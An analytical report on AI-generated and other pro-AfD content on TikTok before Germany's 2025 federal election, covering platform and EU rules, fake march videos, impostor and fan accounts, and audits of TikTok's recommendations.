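# AI-generated pro-AfD content on TikTok before Germany's February 2025 election

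## The election, the AfD on TikTok, and the rules on AI-generated content

Before the German federal election of 23 February 2025, politicians and supporters of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) posted AI-generated images, videos and songs on TikTok to support the party. "AI-generated" here covers any image, video or sound that a generative AI system made wholly or in part. *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that monitors extremism, draws on far-right posts of this kind from five platforms, including TikTok. It was published five days before the vote, but its data end on 18 November 2024, less than two weeks after the government collapsed, so it covers AfD supporters' use of AI before the campaign and very little of the campaign itself.

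AI-generated posts are easy to confuse with other posts. Real footage with a false caption can mislead people just as well but involves no AI. Much of the pro-AfD content on TikTok was ordinary campaign material, such as speech clips or fan montages set to music.

### A snap election

Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat (SPD), had governed with the Greens and the liberal FDP. On 6 November 2024 he dismissed the FDP's leader, Christian Lindner, from the cabinet and so lost his majority. He then called a confidence vote intending to lose it, because that is one of the few ways to bring about an early election in Germany. Parliament voted him down on 16 December, and the president dissolved it on 27 December. The election was held seven months ahead of schedule.

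The conservative CDU/CSU came first with 28.5% of the vote. The AfD came second with 20.8%, double the 10.4% it had won in 2021 and its best result in any nationwide election. The SPD fell to 16.4%. No other party would work with the AfD, and the CDU's Friedrich Merz became chancellor in a coalition with the SPD.

Every party in the outgoing parliament campaigned on TikTok, which had about 23 million users in Germany. *Swipe, Like, Vote* (Bösch and Geusen, 2025), a study for the SPD-aligned Friedrich Ebert Foundation, cites a survey in which 52% of people aged 14 to 29 used TikTok and 82% used Instagram. But Instagram's owner, Meta, had announced that it would not proactively recommend political content, which made TikTok more attractive for campaigning. The AfD won 21% of voters aged 18 to 24, almost exactly its share of the whole electorate, while the Left party won 25% of that age group.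 The AfD's gain since 2021 was larger among these young voters (14 points) than overall (about 10).

### How a video finds viewers

TikTok's main screen is the For You feed, where an algorithm chooses videos mostly from accounts the user does not follow. Bösch and Geusen describe the selection as a repeated test. TikTok first shows a new video to a small number of users, whether the account that posted it is new or established. It then measures how many of them watched to the end, watched again, liked, commented or shared. If the video does well, TikTok shows it to a larger group and repeats the test. In their illustration, the audience grows from 10 users to 100 to 1,000 and so on, until the video's reach stops growing.

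Follower counts matter much less under this system than on older social networks, and Bösch and Geusen left them out of their analysis. Maximilian Krah, the AfD's lead candidate in the 2024 European election, had only about 37,000 followers when Geusen described his account in *How Propaganda Ticks*, yet some of his videos drew up to a million views. Posting often doesn't guarantee a large audience either. Between 1 January and election day, the CDU's party account posted 153 videos that got 19 million views in total, while Heidi Reichinnek, a lead candidate of the Left, posted 29 that got 40 million.

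Views also measure attention rather than approval. Lindner's account had 60.5 million views in those weeks, the second-highest total of any lead candidate, but 39.5 million came from one clip of someone throwing a cake at him. Likes, comments and shares, together called engagement, give slightly more information about how viewers reacted. Researchers often divide engagement by views to get an engagement rate.

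Since TikTok tests every upload separately, a party can post many videos in the hope that one spreads. The newspaper *Die Zeit* analysed 602 TikTok videos from the AfD's circle and concluded that party strategists flooded the platform with simple messages until one went viral. According to the English version, Worldcrunch's *AfD Hate Goes Viral*, about one video in twenty passed a million views. The CDU's 153 videos suggest that volume alone is not enough. Julia Ebner, an extremism researcher at Oxford, told the paper that anger and fear turn into engagement on TikTok. That would favour the AfD, since immigration was the leading topic in the 602 videos. One in four dealt with it, nearly always in a negative tone and often with a link to crime. The videos alone cannot test Ebner's explanation.

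TikTok users can reuse the audio from someone else's video in their own. A catchy song can therefore spread through thousands of clips by people who have never met its maker, and viewers who like it can tap the soundtrack to open a page of other videos that use it.

### A party without a party account

TikTok banned the AfD's federal account, @afd.offiziell, in May 2022 for repeated breaches of its community guidelines. The party entered the 2025 campaign without that account and relied on the accounts of its politicians, parliamentary groups and supporters.

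Each of these was an imperfect substitute. In Germany a parliamentary group, unlike a party, may not use its account to campaign directly. The AfD group in the Bundestag posted 18 videos between January and the election, and still used them to attack opponents. Its most-watched clip, from 11 February, shows Alice Weidel, the party's candidate for chancellor, telling the Greens that they have no business in parliament. Weidel's personal account posted 128 videos in the same period.

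In March 2024 TikTok also penalized a politician's account, telling Krah that it would not recommend his new videos in the For You feed for 90 days. A company spokeswoman confirmed this to DW (2024), the German international broadcaster. Anyone could still visit his page, but the sanction was heavy because the feed supplies most of the audience on TikTok.

Supporters were harder to stop. In the same month, the organisers of a Telegram group called "TikTok Guerilla" were asking people to post Krah's videos on their own accounts, with an iPhone as a raffle prize. Weidel's team took up the idea in the federal campaign. In a video of 8 January 2025, it invited followers to download a graphic or video from Weidel's website, post it on their own channels and send in the link. Each week, three participants would win a signed T-shirt.

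Supporters gave much of their help without the offer of a prize. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas saw them like, share and save far-right videos and fill the comments with hearts in blue, the party's colour. Supporters also downloaded videos and re-uploaded them from other accounts, which AfD politicians urged their followers to do. Re-uploading gives a video another chance to appear in people's feeds and keeps it online if TikTok removes the original account. There was also some central organisation. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that studies online manipulation around elections, reports in *Scroll for a Fake* that it had earlier found evidence on Telegram that the AfD's youth wing coordinated the creation of TikTok accounts.

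Observers disagree about how much of this was planned. *Die Zeit* saw a deliberate, long-standing strategy. Bösch and Geusen agree with CeMAS, a German research centre on extremism, which saw no coherent TikTok strategy and credited the party's strength to a scattered network of enthusiasts. The two readings are closer than they sound. A campaign team announced the T-shirt raffle, for example, but supporters did the posting. Re-uploaded videos also carry no reliable sign of who made them, so a researcher who sees only a pro-AfD clip on an anonymous account usually can't tell whether it came from the party or a supporter.

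### The AfD's early use of generative AI

The first AI-generated image that ISD recorded from the AfD dates from August 2022, three months after the TikTok ban. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas say it appeared on the Facebook page of Norbert Kleinwächter, a member of the Bundestag. They also date the earliest AI post by the party's main account to that month, but do not explain how the two claims fit together. The federal party had already lost its TikTok account when it began to use AI, so AI images on the platform had to be posted by politicians, other outlets or supporters.

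German media first noticed the AfD's use of AI images in March 2023, after Kleinwächter posted one that showed migrants as a public threat. The party's official accounts later published AI images and short video sequences that contrasted menacing immigrants with blond, blue-eyed Germans or mocked other parties. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that the AfD often commissioned such material from Tannwald Media, an agency owned by the far-right activist Alexander Kleine. Sandro Scheer, the party's district chairman in Göppingen, openly discussed the use of AI in an interview with a public broadcaster.

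Other parties also used generative AI. On 10 January 2025 the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a populist party that had split from the Left, posted a video of a speech by its general secretary, illustrated with AI-generated scenes, including one of a man in a suit drinking sparkling wine on a plane. Bösch and Geusen thought the video was badly suited to TikTok.

### The rules in force in February 2025

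TikTok's own rules were the most specific. The community guidelines that TikTok (2024) put into effect on 17 May 2024 define AI-generated content broadly, including paintings, cartoons and anime as well as lifelike pictures. But creators must label AI-generated or edited media only if it shows "realistic-appearing scenes or people", meaning something that would lead a viewer to believe that the person is real or that the event took place. For example, they must label an AI clip that looks like phone footage of a street crime, but not an AI painting of a German eagle. They may use TikTok's built-in label or add their own clear caption, watermark or sticker.

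TikTok bans AI-generated or edited media, even when labelled, if it "falsely shows public figures in certain contexts", which include making an endorsement and being endorsed. Politicians count as public figures. ISD's study quotes an older wording, also found on TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* page, that barred the synthetic likeness of a public figure "when used for political or commercial endorsements". The later wording adds endorsements of the public figure by someone else, and it applies where the depiction is false.

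In May 2024 TikTok also began labelling some AI-generated uploads automatically by reading Content Credentials, metadata that records how a file was made. Many files carry no such metadata, and TikTok (2024) warned in its announcement that the number of automatic labels might increase only gradually. An AI video may therefore be unlabelled because its creator did not disclose the use of AI, because the file had no metadata, or both.

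Several other TikTok rules bear on the campaign:

- Real footage out of context falls under "repurposed media". If it could mislead people about a developing topic of public importance, TikTok keeps it out of the For You feed but does not necessarily delete it.
- Fan accounts may exist as long as the account name makes clear what they are. A disclosure in the @username is not enough.
- Anyone whose account TikTok has banned may not open a new one, or use another existing one, to get around the ban.
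- Politicians and parties may not buy political advertising, and creators may not take payment to support or oppose a candidate.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the largest platforms and does not require individual users to label anything. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires these companies to assess at least once a year the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The companies must consider how their recommender systems, their content moderation and manipulation of the service through inauthentic accounts affect these risks.

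Article 35 of the DSA then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. These "may include, where applicable", several listed options, one of which is AI labelling (point (k)). This point covers generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. A platform can mark such items prominently and give users an easy way to indicate them.

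The European Commission gave more detailed advice in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), published in April 2024 with that year's elections in mind. Paragraph 39 covers services that people can use to create AI content, and paragraph 40 covers services that people can use to spread it, which is TikTok's role here. Paragraph 40 recommends that platforms consider clear labels for deepfakes, which it describes in nearly the same words as the DSA, and that labels stay on posts when other users share them. Elsewhere, the Commission advises platforms to limit how far their recommender systems amplify deceptive AI-generated content during elections, and to weigh the effect of such measures on free expression, including parody and satire.

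The guidelines recommend that election measures be in place one to six months before an electoral period. This timing was awkward for Germany's snap election, which came only about fifteen weeks after Scholz's coalition fell.

The EU's AI Act has a more direct rule in Article 50(4), which requires deepfakes to be disclosed, but it did not yet apply in February 2025. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). The Commission had only recommended that platforms bring their policies into line with the Act early.

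## What the collected posts and fact-checked videos show

The main evidence on what far-right AI posts looked like before the election is a collection of 883 posts that Hiller and Maristany de las Casas assembled for ISD. The posts came from 92 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube, and date from 13 April 2023 to 18 November 2024.

### How ISD built its collection

The analysts searched by hand. On Facebook, Instagram and X, they started from a list of official AfD accounts, aimed for about 200 posts per platform, and took roughly half from the party and its politicians. The party had no TikTok account of its own, so there they collected posts that the For You feed recommended. Only 19% of the TikTok posts came from AfD politicians or local branches. Far-right media outlets and supporters posted the rest.

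To decide whether a post was AI-generated, the analysts looked for visible faults such as deformed hands, garbled lettering, glossy skin, or lip movements that didn't match the speech. They also ran individual posts through TrueMedia.org, a service that combined several automatic detectors for faces, images and sound. They included a post if it had at least one visible fault or if TrueMedia found "substantial evidence of manipulation".

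This rule can miss AI content and can also flag content made without AI. A good fake has no visible faults, and large text or a filter can hide the faults of a bad one, so Hiller and Maristany de las Casas think there was more AI content than they found. But their list of signs also included unrealistic scenes, such as government politicians dressed as homeless people, and people can also make such pictures with ordinary photo-editing software. They give no estimate of how often they were wrong.

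The TikTok sample also probably leans towards popular posts because the analysts used the For You feed. It gives some idea of what a person interested in far-right content might have seen. It can't show how common AI content was on TikTok, partly because the analysts had a quota and would have stopped at about 200 posts whether TikTok held a thousand such posts or a million. The sample therefore doesn't support Hiller and Maristany de las Casas's claim that TikTok "stood out" partly because of the volume of far-right AI content there.

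In October 2024, however, the analysts recorded only one AI post by the AfD's own accounts on TikTok, compared with 26 on X, 21 on Instagram and four on Facebook. The monthly TikTok count never rose above three from May to October. Differences in search method may explain part of the gap.

### Blond Germans, eagles and songs

The TikTok posts in the collection were less openly hostile than those from other platforms. Idealised blond, blue-eyed Germans and appeals to support the AfD were especially common. Across the whole collection, posts on these patriotic themes showed muscular men, women looking after the family, and a great eagle watching over the nation. In one picture, a blond boy strokes a weak eagle under the words "Please wake up! We need you."

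One TikTok page specialised in AI videos of a future Germany in which the AfD governs and has solved the country's social and economic problems. Viewers are unlikely to mistake these videos for news footage. Like the eagle imagery, they are closer to advertising than to a hoax.

Attacks on migrants made up 13% of the TikTok posts, compared with 23% on X, 27% on YouTube, 38% on Instagram and 41% on Facebook. These figures include both calls for "remigration" (the far right's word for the mass deportation of people of immigrant origin) and posts that portray migrants as criminals or as living off welfare. One TikTok image shows people of colour laughing at a laptop because Scholz has told Germans that these people would come to work.

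Hiller and Maristany de las Casas attribute the difference between the platforms to format, saying that short videos suit displays of support while Facebook's mix of images and text invites discussion. The difference may also come from their sampling, because AfD accounts, which often posted anti-migrant images, supplied half of the Facebook sample but less than a fifth of the TikTok sample. No one can separate the two effects using the published figures.

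The collection also contains 102 AI-generated music videos, some of them vicious. One warns German women against relationships with Muslim men and shows a Muslim man abusing a blonde woman.

A much simpler song became a fixture of the AfD's fan culture. Bösch and Geusen describe a techno track, called "BeatBackdrop" on TikTok, in which a man repeats "Deutschland braucht die AfD" ("Germany needs the AfD"). By 24 February 2025, the day after the election, TikTok users had put it in 9,004 videos. Bösch and Geusen say only that its maker "presumably" used generative AI.

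For comparison, 3,292 videos in February used a real recording of Jan van Aken, a lead candidate of the Left, saying the problem was men, not migration. The AfD song's higher video count doesn't show that it reached more people. Five of the videos with van Aken's voice collected over 1.2 million likes, and Bösch and Geusen give no equivalent figure for the song.

The number of AI-generated videos also depends heavily on whether the definition includes real footage set to the song. If a supporter films a real street and adds the track, the footage is genuine, but the audio is probably AI-generated. Counting such clips would add thousands of videos to the total, and a researcher looking for deformed hands would miss nearly all of them.

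### What the like counts show

Most of the hostile music videos got little engagement, typically between 10 and 500 likes and shares on TikTok and YouTube. But six of 103 TikTok videos got more than 10,000 likes and 500 shares each, and all six called on viewers to support the AfD to "save Germany". Hiller and Maristany de las Casas don't explain how these 103 videos relate to the roughly 200 posts they collected from TikTok. The others may have been still images.

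The reported averages were around 9,500 likes for TikTok posts about saving Germany and about 2,000 for posts that glorified blond Germans, German traditions or the fight for freedom. An average can be misleading when a few posts get far more likes than the rest. For example, if nine videos get 500 likes each and a tenth gets 90,500, the average is 9,500, but the median, or middle value, is 500.

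Hiller and Maristany de las Casas warn that two popular videos distorted their YouTube averages, but they give no medians. Popular videos probably distorted the TikTok averages too, because all six hits there had the same theme.

The TikTok average for remigration posts, about 5,200 likes, is even less reliable. Anti-migrant posts made up 13% of about 200, or roughly 26, and only some of these called for remigration, so one or two popular videos could have produced the whole effect.

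The three AI-generated "influencers" that ISD described were active on platforms other than TikTok and had little success. "Larissa Wagner", supposedly a 22-year-old from Brandenburg, posted on Instagram and X, "Sophia" on X, and "Lara", a character from a far-right novel, on Instagram. Their posts rarely drew more than ten comments, some of which mocked them for being artificial.

### Who made the images, and how the party defends them

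The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s investigation of Tannwald Media, the agency that often produced AI material for the AfD, found connections between the agency, the party and other pages that share far-right AI content, according to Hiller and Maristany de las Casas. Some pages that look like an enthusiast's hobby may therefore have professional links to the party. ISD doesn't name the connected pages or say whether any were on TikTok.

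The only defence from the party that ISD mentions is the openness of the district chairman Sandro Scheer about the practice, which is more an acknowledgement than a justification. ISD contrasts his openness with the few AfD posts that disclosed their use of AI, usually in tiny print. Some of the influencers' followers did justify the practice, writing that it didn't matter whether the woman was real because "the message is what counts".

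That defence is reasonable for an illustration such as a painted eagle, since parties have long hired illustrators and few people would call a drawing on a poster a lie. It is much weaker for an invented crime or crowd, because the message depends on the event having happened. ISD found such images too. For instance, the weekly *Junge Freiheit* used AI in short videos on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and some scenes showed large crowds protesting against immigration and supporting the AfD.

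### Instagram in the last six weeks

ISD's sample barely reaches the campaign. *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) covers the campaign itself, but on Instagram. The researchers downloaded everything that the main parties and five youth organisations posted between 12 January and 23 February 2025 and looked for images generated entirely by AI. ISD used a broader category that included posts with some AI-generated elements.

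They found 68 among 1,868 images, which is 3.6%, although the paper's figure is 3.8%. The AfD posted 39 of them, the SPD's youth organisation 13, the Bavarian CSU eight, the BSW three and the Left's youth organisation two. The study did not include the AfD's youth wing.

AI images made up around half of what the AfD posted, and this share was stable throughout the campaign. This implies that the party posted only about 80 images in six weeks, so its heavy use of AI barely affects the overall percentage. ISD had found AI content in 19% of the AfD's Instagram posts between May and October 2024. Geise and colleagues used a stricter definition than ISD and still got a higher figure, so the AfD probably relied more on AI once the campaign began.

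Nearly three quarters of the 68 images looked like photographs, and none carried an AI label. The AfD made particular use of portraits of invented ordinary citizens, imitating a standard form of campaign advertising in which a real supporter vouches for the party. Other AfD images attacked opponents, including one from 6 February that combined two figures of Friedrich Merz to accuse the CDU of financing terror against itself.

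Geise and colleagues wanted to confirm their coders' judgements with two automatic detectors, which score images from 0 (probably not AI) to 1 (probably AI). For the images the coders had identified as AI-generated, the median score was 0.77 from one detector and 0.02 from the other. The researchers abandoned the detectors and relied on the coders, whose agreement with one another they had tested on only ten posts.

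The coders may still have been right, since text and logos on the images may have caused the software to misclassify them. But the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any count that depends on such tools, including ISD's, although TrueMedia was a different service.

Geise and colleagues suspect they would find similar results on other platforms, but they call this speculative. It is especially doubtful for TikTok, because the study left out politicians' personal accounts, which the AfD relied on there.

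### The marches for the AfD

The best-documented fakes on TikTok during the campaign are videos of enormous marches for the AfD. The German newsroom Correctiv exposed them first. According to a summary of its report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, the videos include chants of "East, East, East Germany". Some of the videos had millions of views. The accounts that posted them had names such as "Alice Weidel Fan" and "AfD John".

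Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fake TikTok videos show hundreds of thousands marching for AfD in Germany*, confirmed the finding for the broadcaster Euronews. Fact-checkers there ran the videos through image detectors and concluded that many were not AI-generated. These videos showed real crowds at other events, including protests against the AfD. One appears to show a demonstration in Hamburg in January 2024, when tens of thousands of people marched against the far right after news of a secret meeting on mass deportation attended by AfD members.

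In several videos, someone had replaced the original sound with an AI-generated crowd chanting "east, east, east". AfD supporters don't typically use this chant, but the party is strong in the eastern states of Thuringia and Saxony. Replacing the sound hid the marchers' slogans, which would have revealed that they were protesting against the far right.

The march videos therefore don't all belong in the same category:

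| What the video contained | Is it AI-generated content? |
|---|---|
| Real footage of another event, original sound, false caption | No |
| Real footage of another event, AI-made chanting, false caption | Yes, in part (the sound) |

Euronews nevertheless presented its check as part of a story about "AI-generated propaganda", and the incident database lists the marches among AI incidents. The deception came mainly from a false caption. It didn't depend on AI, though AI made some of the videos more convincing.

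The evidence that the marches were fake is also much stronger than a detector score. Nilsson-Julien points out that no outdoor AfD gathering in the preceding weeks had drawn hundreds of thousands of people. A memorial rally after the attack on the Magdeburg Christmas market in December drew 3,500, and a campaign event in Halle where Elon Musk made a surprise appearance drew 4,500.

### From borrowed crowds to generated ones

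People continued to fake protests with unrelated footage and AI-generated images after the election. In September 2025, they used both to suggest that London's far-right protests were spreading across Europe, Jones (2025) reported for Euronews in *Unrelated and AI-generated images used to suggest far-right protests are spreading*. Real anti-immigration rallies had taken place in several countries, but the posts exaggerated their scale.

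A year later, AI was generating entire scenes. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) describes videos of protests that never took place, supposedly filmed in Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom. *KI-Videos auf TikTok* (Wannenmacher, 2026), a summary for the fact-checking site Mimikama, describes a common pattern in which thousands of people wave flags while a reporter holds a microphone with a real broadcaster's logo. The crowd is angry about "the state of the country" but makes no specific demands. The video ends with a request for viewers to comment, for example with the name of their city, which helps it spread.

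One of the German videos shows a vast crowd at the Brandenburg Gate under the words "mass protests in Berlin". Several of the German videos include lines supporting the AfD, while videos from other countries name other parties.

These videos are harder to debunk than the 2025 march videos. Fact-checkers can trace borrowed footage to the original event, but an AI-generated crowd has no original footage to find, so Euronews had to look for mistakes. In a Portuguese video, it found two that a viewer who doesn't know Lisbon would have missed. A building stands where the river Tagus should be, and the broadcaster RTP confirmed that the woman holding an RTP microphone did not work for it.

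The 2026 videos were made with better technology but didn't obviously reach a larger audience. Some passed 300,000 views, while some of the 2025 march videos had millions. The comparison is rough because fact-checkers chose both sets for being conspicuous.

Nobody knows who made the videos of September 2026. Wannenmacher stresses that Euronews offers no evidence of a party behind them, and that they may not all have the same source. Money is a plausible motive. *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, traced more than 5,800 videos of alleged protests in 18 countries to 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated content. The videos had over 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each. Some account holders built up a following and then sold the account, while others were paid through TikTok's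 creator programme. A pro-AfD slogan in such a video may be there only because it attracts comments.

Unlike the AfD's Instagram images, the 2026 protest videos carried a notice from TikTok that they were AI-generated. Many viewers still took the protests for real and argued about them in the comments. Wannenmacher suggests one reason is that viewers can accept that a video was made with AI and still believe the demonstration happened. TikTok's rules also prohibit AI videos that mislead people about important public matters, even if they are labeled. Euronews asked TikTok about the videos, and Wannenmacher thinks it is up to the company to say whether they fall under that ban.

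## Which accounts spread pro-AfD videos, and how far they reached

Some researchers looked for TikTok accounts that promoted the AfD and counted their posts. Others recorded which videos TikTok showed to its users. Hardly any separated AI-generated videos from the rest, so nearly all their figures cover pro-AfD content of every kind.

### Accounts that pose as the party

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) uses the term "murky accounts" for pages that look like the official account of a party or politician but aren't, and that aren't labelled as fan or parody pages. *Scroll, Like, Deceive* (Giannaccini, Denkovski and Allen, 2025) describes DRI's search for them. Between 29 January and 10 February 2025, three researchers searched TikTok for the names of parties and leading politicians, spending equal time on each party. An independent journalist also sent them accounts.

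Of the 138 murky accounts found, 95 promoted the AfD, 19 the CDU, 18 the Greens, four the Left and two the FDP. Most of the AfD accounts (56) imitated the party, with names such as "afd_deutschland5" and "afd_deutschland6". TikTok had banned the party's real federal account, so users could not compare the imitations with it. Others posed as politicians, including Weidel (ten accounts) and the party's leader in Thuringia, Björn Höcke (nine).

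To find impostor accounts, the researchers looked for slightly altered names, copied profile pictures and sudden bursts of posts after a long silence. They excluded accounts with a verification badge or a "fan page" label. They believe this left very few false positives, if any. But parties in the EU don't have to verify their accounts, so a real local branch without a badge can look like an impostor. For example, the researchers included an account in the name of the AfD in Osnabrück because they could not confirm that it was official, so it may have been genuine.

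Between 8 January and 10 February, 55 of the 138 accounts posted 937 videos, and 909 of these came from pro-AfD accounts. Of the 37 accounts that imitated the CDU or the Greens, 22 had never posted a video.

The pro-AfD videos averaged about 5,300 views, for a total of around 4.8 million in almost five weeks. A single clip of the cake thrown at Lindner got eight times that total. The AfD dominated this kind of account, but the accounts DRI found had a small audience by the standards of the campaign.

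Likes, comments and shares on the videos came to about 13% of views, compared with 4% for the CDU's official account. This may be because the videos mostly reached people who already supported the AfD. Murky accounts may also have liked one another's videos, but DRI could not check for shared followers because it found TikTok's data access for researchers too difficult to use.

Twenty of the pro-AfD accounts posted their first video in January 2025, which Giannaccini and colleagues read as a possible build-up before the vote. But TikTok removes such accounts when it finds them, as it later did with most of these, so a search at any time will turn up many recent ones, which could also explain the pattern. The similar usernames could come from a single operator or from imitation, and DRI draws no firm conclusion about coordination.

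DRI noticed AI-generated content on the murky accounts, such as invented people dressed in AfD blue, but did not count it. The most popular videos on the pro-AfD accounts were typically ordinary ones, showing Weidel speaking or the party rising in the polls. AI-generated content is probably more common in DRI's sample than among pro-AfD accounts in general, because the researchers treated repeated use of manipulated images as a sign that an account was inauthentic. The sample would therefore also be a poor basis for estimating how common AI-generated content was.

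### The fan accounts

Openly declared fan pages, which DRI left out, were far more numerous. Bösch and Geusen cite a count of 12,790 AfD fan accounts by the Amadeu Antonio Foundation, which campaigns against right-wing extremism, and the Else-Frenkel-Brunswik-Institut, a research institute. The SPD came next with 873, and the BSW had 74.

According to the investigative outlet VSquare, the same research found in mid-January that the AfD and its supporters could produce up to 2,000 original posts a day. If that figure and the count of fan accounts cover the same accounts, at least five in six posted nothing original even on a busy day. The number of fan accounts therefore overstates how many people were actively campaigning, also because one person can run several accounts.

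Supporters posted much more than the AfD itself, which fits CeMAS's description of a scattered network of supporters. CeMAS's *Authoritarian Strategies Online* (2025) puts the party's own output at about 5,700 TikTok videos between November 2024 and February 2025, or roughly 50 a day. CeMAS also tracked Russian influence campaigns, which are separate from these domestic supporters.

The fan-account count doesn't measure AI use, and CeMAS's TikTok figure covers all videos, not just AI-generated ones. CeMAS looked for AI-generated content on X instead, and found AI-generated elements in 6.5% of the images it examined in AfD posts.

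Many of the fans' videos were "edits", short montages of existing footage with music and effects. Bösch and Geusen searched for hashtags combining a candidate's name with the word "edit" and found 2,252 videos for Weidel, 276 for the Green candidate Robert Habeck, 237 for Reichinnek and 22 for Scholz. The search missed edits without such a hashtag, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A hashtag search also can't show which edits use an AI-made song.

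### What TikTok recommended to artificial users

Counting accounts reveals how much supporters posted, but not what TikTok showed users. To find out, researchers can ask real users to donate their feeds, which requires many volunteers, or they can run a sock-puppet audit, in which they set up artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends.

The largest audit of the campaign was *Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert?*, a University of Potsdam study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Verwiebe, Philipp and colleagues (2025) created 268 profiles of fictional people aged 21 to 25 across four platforms and collected about 2.6 million posts between 22 January and election day. TikTok accounted for 72 of the profiles and 515,117 of the posts.

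Each profile spent about an hour a day on its platform. Software scrolled through the feed and checked each video's description for keywords that fit the profile's interests, such as "Bundestagswahlen2025" or "comedy". When a keyword matched, the software played the video for up to two minutes and had a 25% chance of liking it. Most profiles had no political leaning, but across the four platforms, 24 leaned right and 19 leaned left.

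On TikTok, a video tagged #afd appeared after 11 to 12 minutes on average. The first CDU/CSU hashtag took 31 minutes, the SPD's 70 and the FDP's more than 90. Just over half of all party hashtags in the feeds belonged to the AfD, compared with 15% for the CDU/CSU and about 12% for the Left. However, only 3.5% of posts (17,896) had a party hashtag.

The study's design may have inflated the AfD's lead. The software running the profiles liked videos with matching keywords, and Verwiebe and colleagues found that the AfD and BSW used hashtags more often than the Greens and FDP. Frequent hashtags make a party's videos easier for the software to detect and like, and TikTok may then recommend similar videos.

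This problem affects their second measure less because it counts videos from known official accounts, with or without hashtags. The table compares each party's share of official uploads from 1 January to 23 February with its share of the official videos that appeared in the feeds, counting repeats. The last two columns give averages for the distinct videos the profiles saw.

| Party | Share of uploads | Share of appearances in feeds | Likes per video | Comments per video |
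|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 21.5% | 37.4% | 26,364 | 1,648 |
| Left | 9.7% | 27.6% | 35,282 | 622 |
| SPD | 24.1% | 14.1% | 30,240 | 1,409 |
| BSW | 3.1% | 8.3% | 20,119 | 1,127 |
| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% | 19,100 | 901 |
| CDU/CSU | 17.1% | 4.9% | 3,959 | 934 |
| FDP | 7.6% | 1.4% | 33,303 | 1,140 |

The AfD appeared most often, but the Left's share of the feeds was almost three times its share of uploads, compared with about 1.7 times for the AfD. So TikTok did not favour the far right alone. Weidel's account alone supplied 2,764 of the 3,181 appearances by official AfD videos over the whole audit.

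A gap between uploads and appearances doesn't prove political bias, because TikTok promotes videos that do well. A party with more engaging videos would be over-represented even if the algorithm ignored politics. The SPD's results are harder to explain. Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse (2025) point out in *Democracy in the feed?*, a policy brief on the audit, that the party's videos got plenty of likes and comments but appeared relatively rarely.

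They suggest that tone may affect how often a party's posts appear. Coders at Potsdam judged 90% of the BSW's TikTok posts to be critical, 83% of the Left's and 70% of the AfD's, compared with between 40% and 57% for the other parties. These three parties also appeared more often than expected from their uploads. However, the coders examined only 30 posts per party, and seven parties are too few to establish a cause. The coders also recorded features such as humour, music and text on the image, but not whether a post was AI-generated.

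### DRI's smaller feed test

DRI ran a similar test by hand in the last week of the campaign. For *Filtered for You* (2025), Weinmann, Denkovski and Giannaccini set up five fictional users on both TikTok and Instagram and scrolled for 30 minutes a day on each account from 17 to 21 February. They collected 1,000 videos. About half of the TikTok videos were political, compared with 37% on Instagram.

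On TikTok, the user who liked AfD and BSW content saw the highest share of political videos, at 79%, and the user with no political interests saw none. The Potsdam result looks very different, with at least 71 of the 72 TikTok profiles seeing each party's hashtags at some point. But DRI's finding of no political videos comes from one account that ran for two and a half hours, while the Potsdam profiles ran for a month and most had some interest in politics.

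Weinmann and colleagues also report that political videos that didn't match a user's preferences were mostly "extreme right-wing". For the user who followed the CDU and FDP, 63% of the mismatched videos were about the AfD, but that figure includes videos against the party, so the evidence for this claim is weaker than it sounds.

The study mentions only ten AI-generated videos, all on Instagram, which show Scholz in scenes such as cooking or punching the air in parliament. It reports none on TikTok, but it did not check systematically for AI.

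### Ahead in hashtags, behind in likes

In *#bundestagswahl*, Kinast and Marquart (2026) used TikTok's research interface to collect nearly 48,000 posts from the campaign and counted the party hashtags. The AfD's were the most common throughout. On election day, #afd appeared almost three times as often as the next party's hashtag, according to *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*, a University of Copenhagen news page about the study. That page lists the parties' seats in parliament incorrectly.

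Most of this visibility came from ordinary users, some of whom were criticising the party. Videos tagged #afd count whether they mock Weidel or praise her. Even #noafd doesn't reliably identify critical videos, since DRI found murky accounts using it. Hashtags also don't show whether a video is AI-generated.

Among official accounts, the AfD trailed some of its rivals in likes. From 1 January to election day, the Left's party account collected 6.3 million likes, according to Bösch and Geusen. The account of the AfD's parliamentary group got 742,000, about the same as the SPD's and the Greens' party accounts. Among the lead candidates, Scholz had 5.2 million likes, Reichinnek 4.5 million and Weidel 3.6 million.

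The Left got more likes than the AfD partly because it posted more. The Left's account published 122 videos, averaging about 52,000 likes each, while the AfD group's account published 18, averaging about 41,000. Volume doesn't explain why Weidel got fewer likes than Reichinnek, since Weidel posted more than four times as many videos.

The AfD could lead in hashtags but trail in likes because its support was spread over thousands of unofficial accounts, whose likes aren't counted in a ranking of official accounts. The 909 pro-AfD videos from the murky accounts DRI identified received about 543,000 likes, almost three quarters of the AfD group's total, and DRI had found only a small part of the network.

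The Potsdam audit found that the AfD also led in recommendations among official accounts, so that lead needs a separate explanation. The AfD's videos drew the most comments per video, and Weidel received more comments than any other candidate. Comments help a video spread, and they may come from angry opponents, who are unlikely to like the video. A divisive video can therefore spread widely without being especially well liked. SPD videos also drew many comments without the same success, so comments can explain only part of the AfD's lead.

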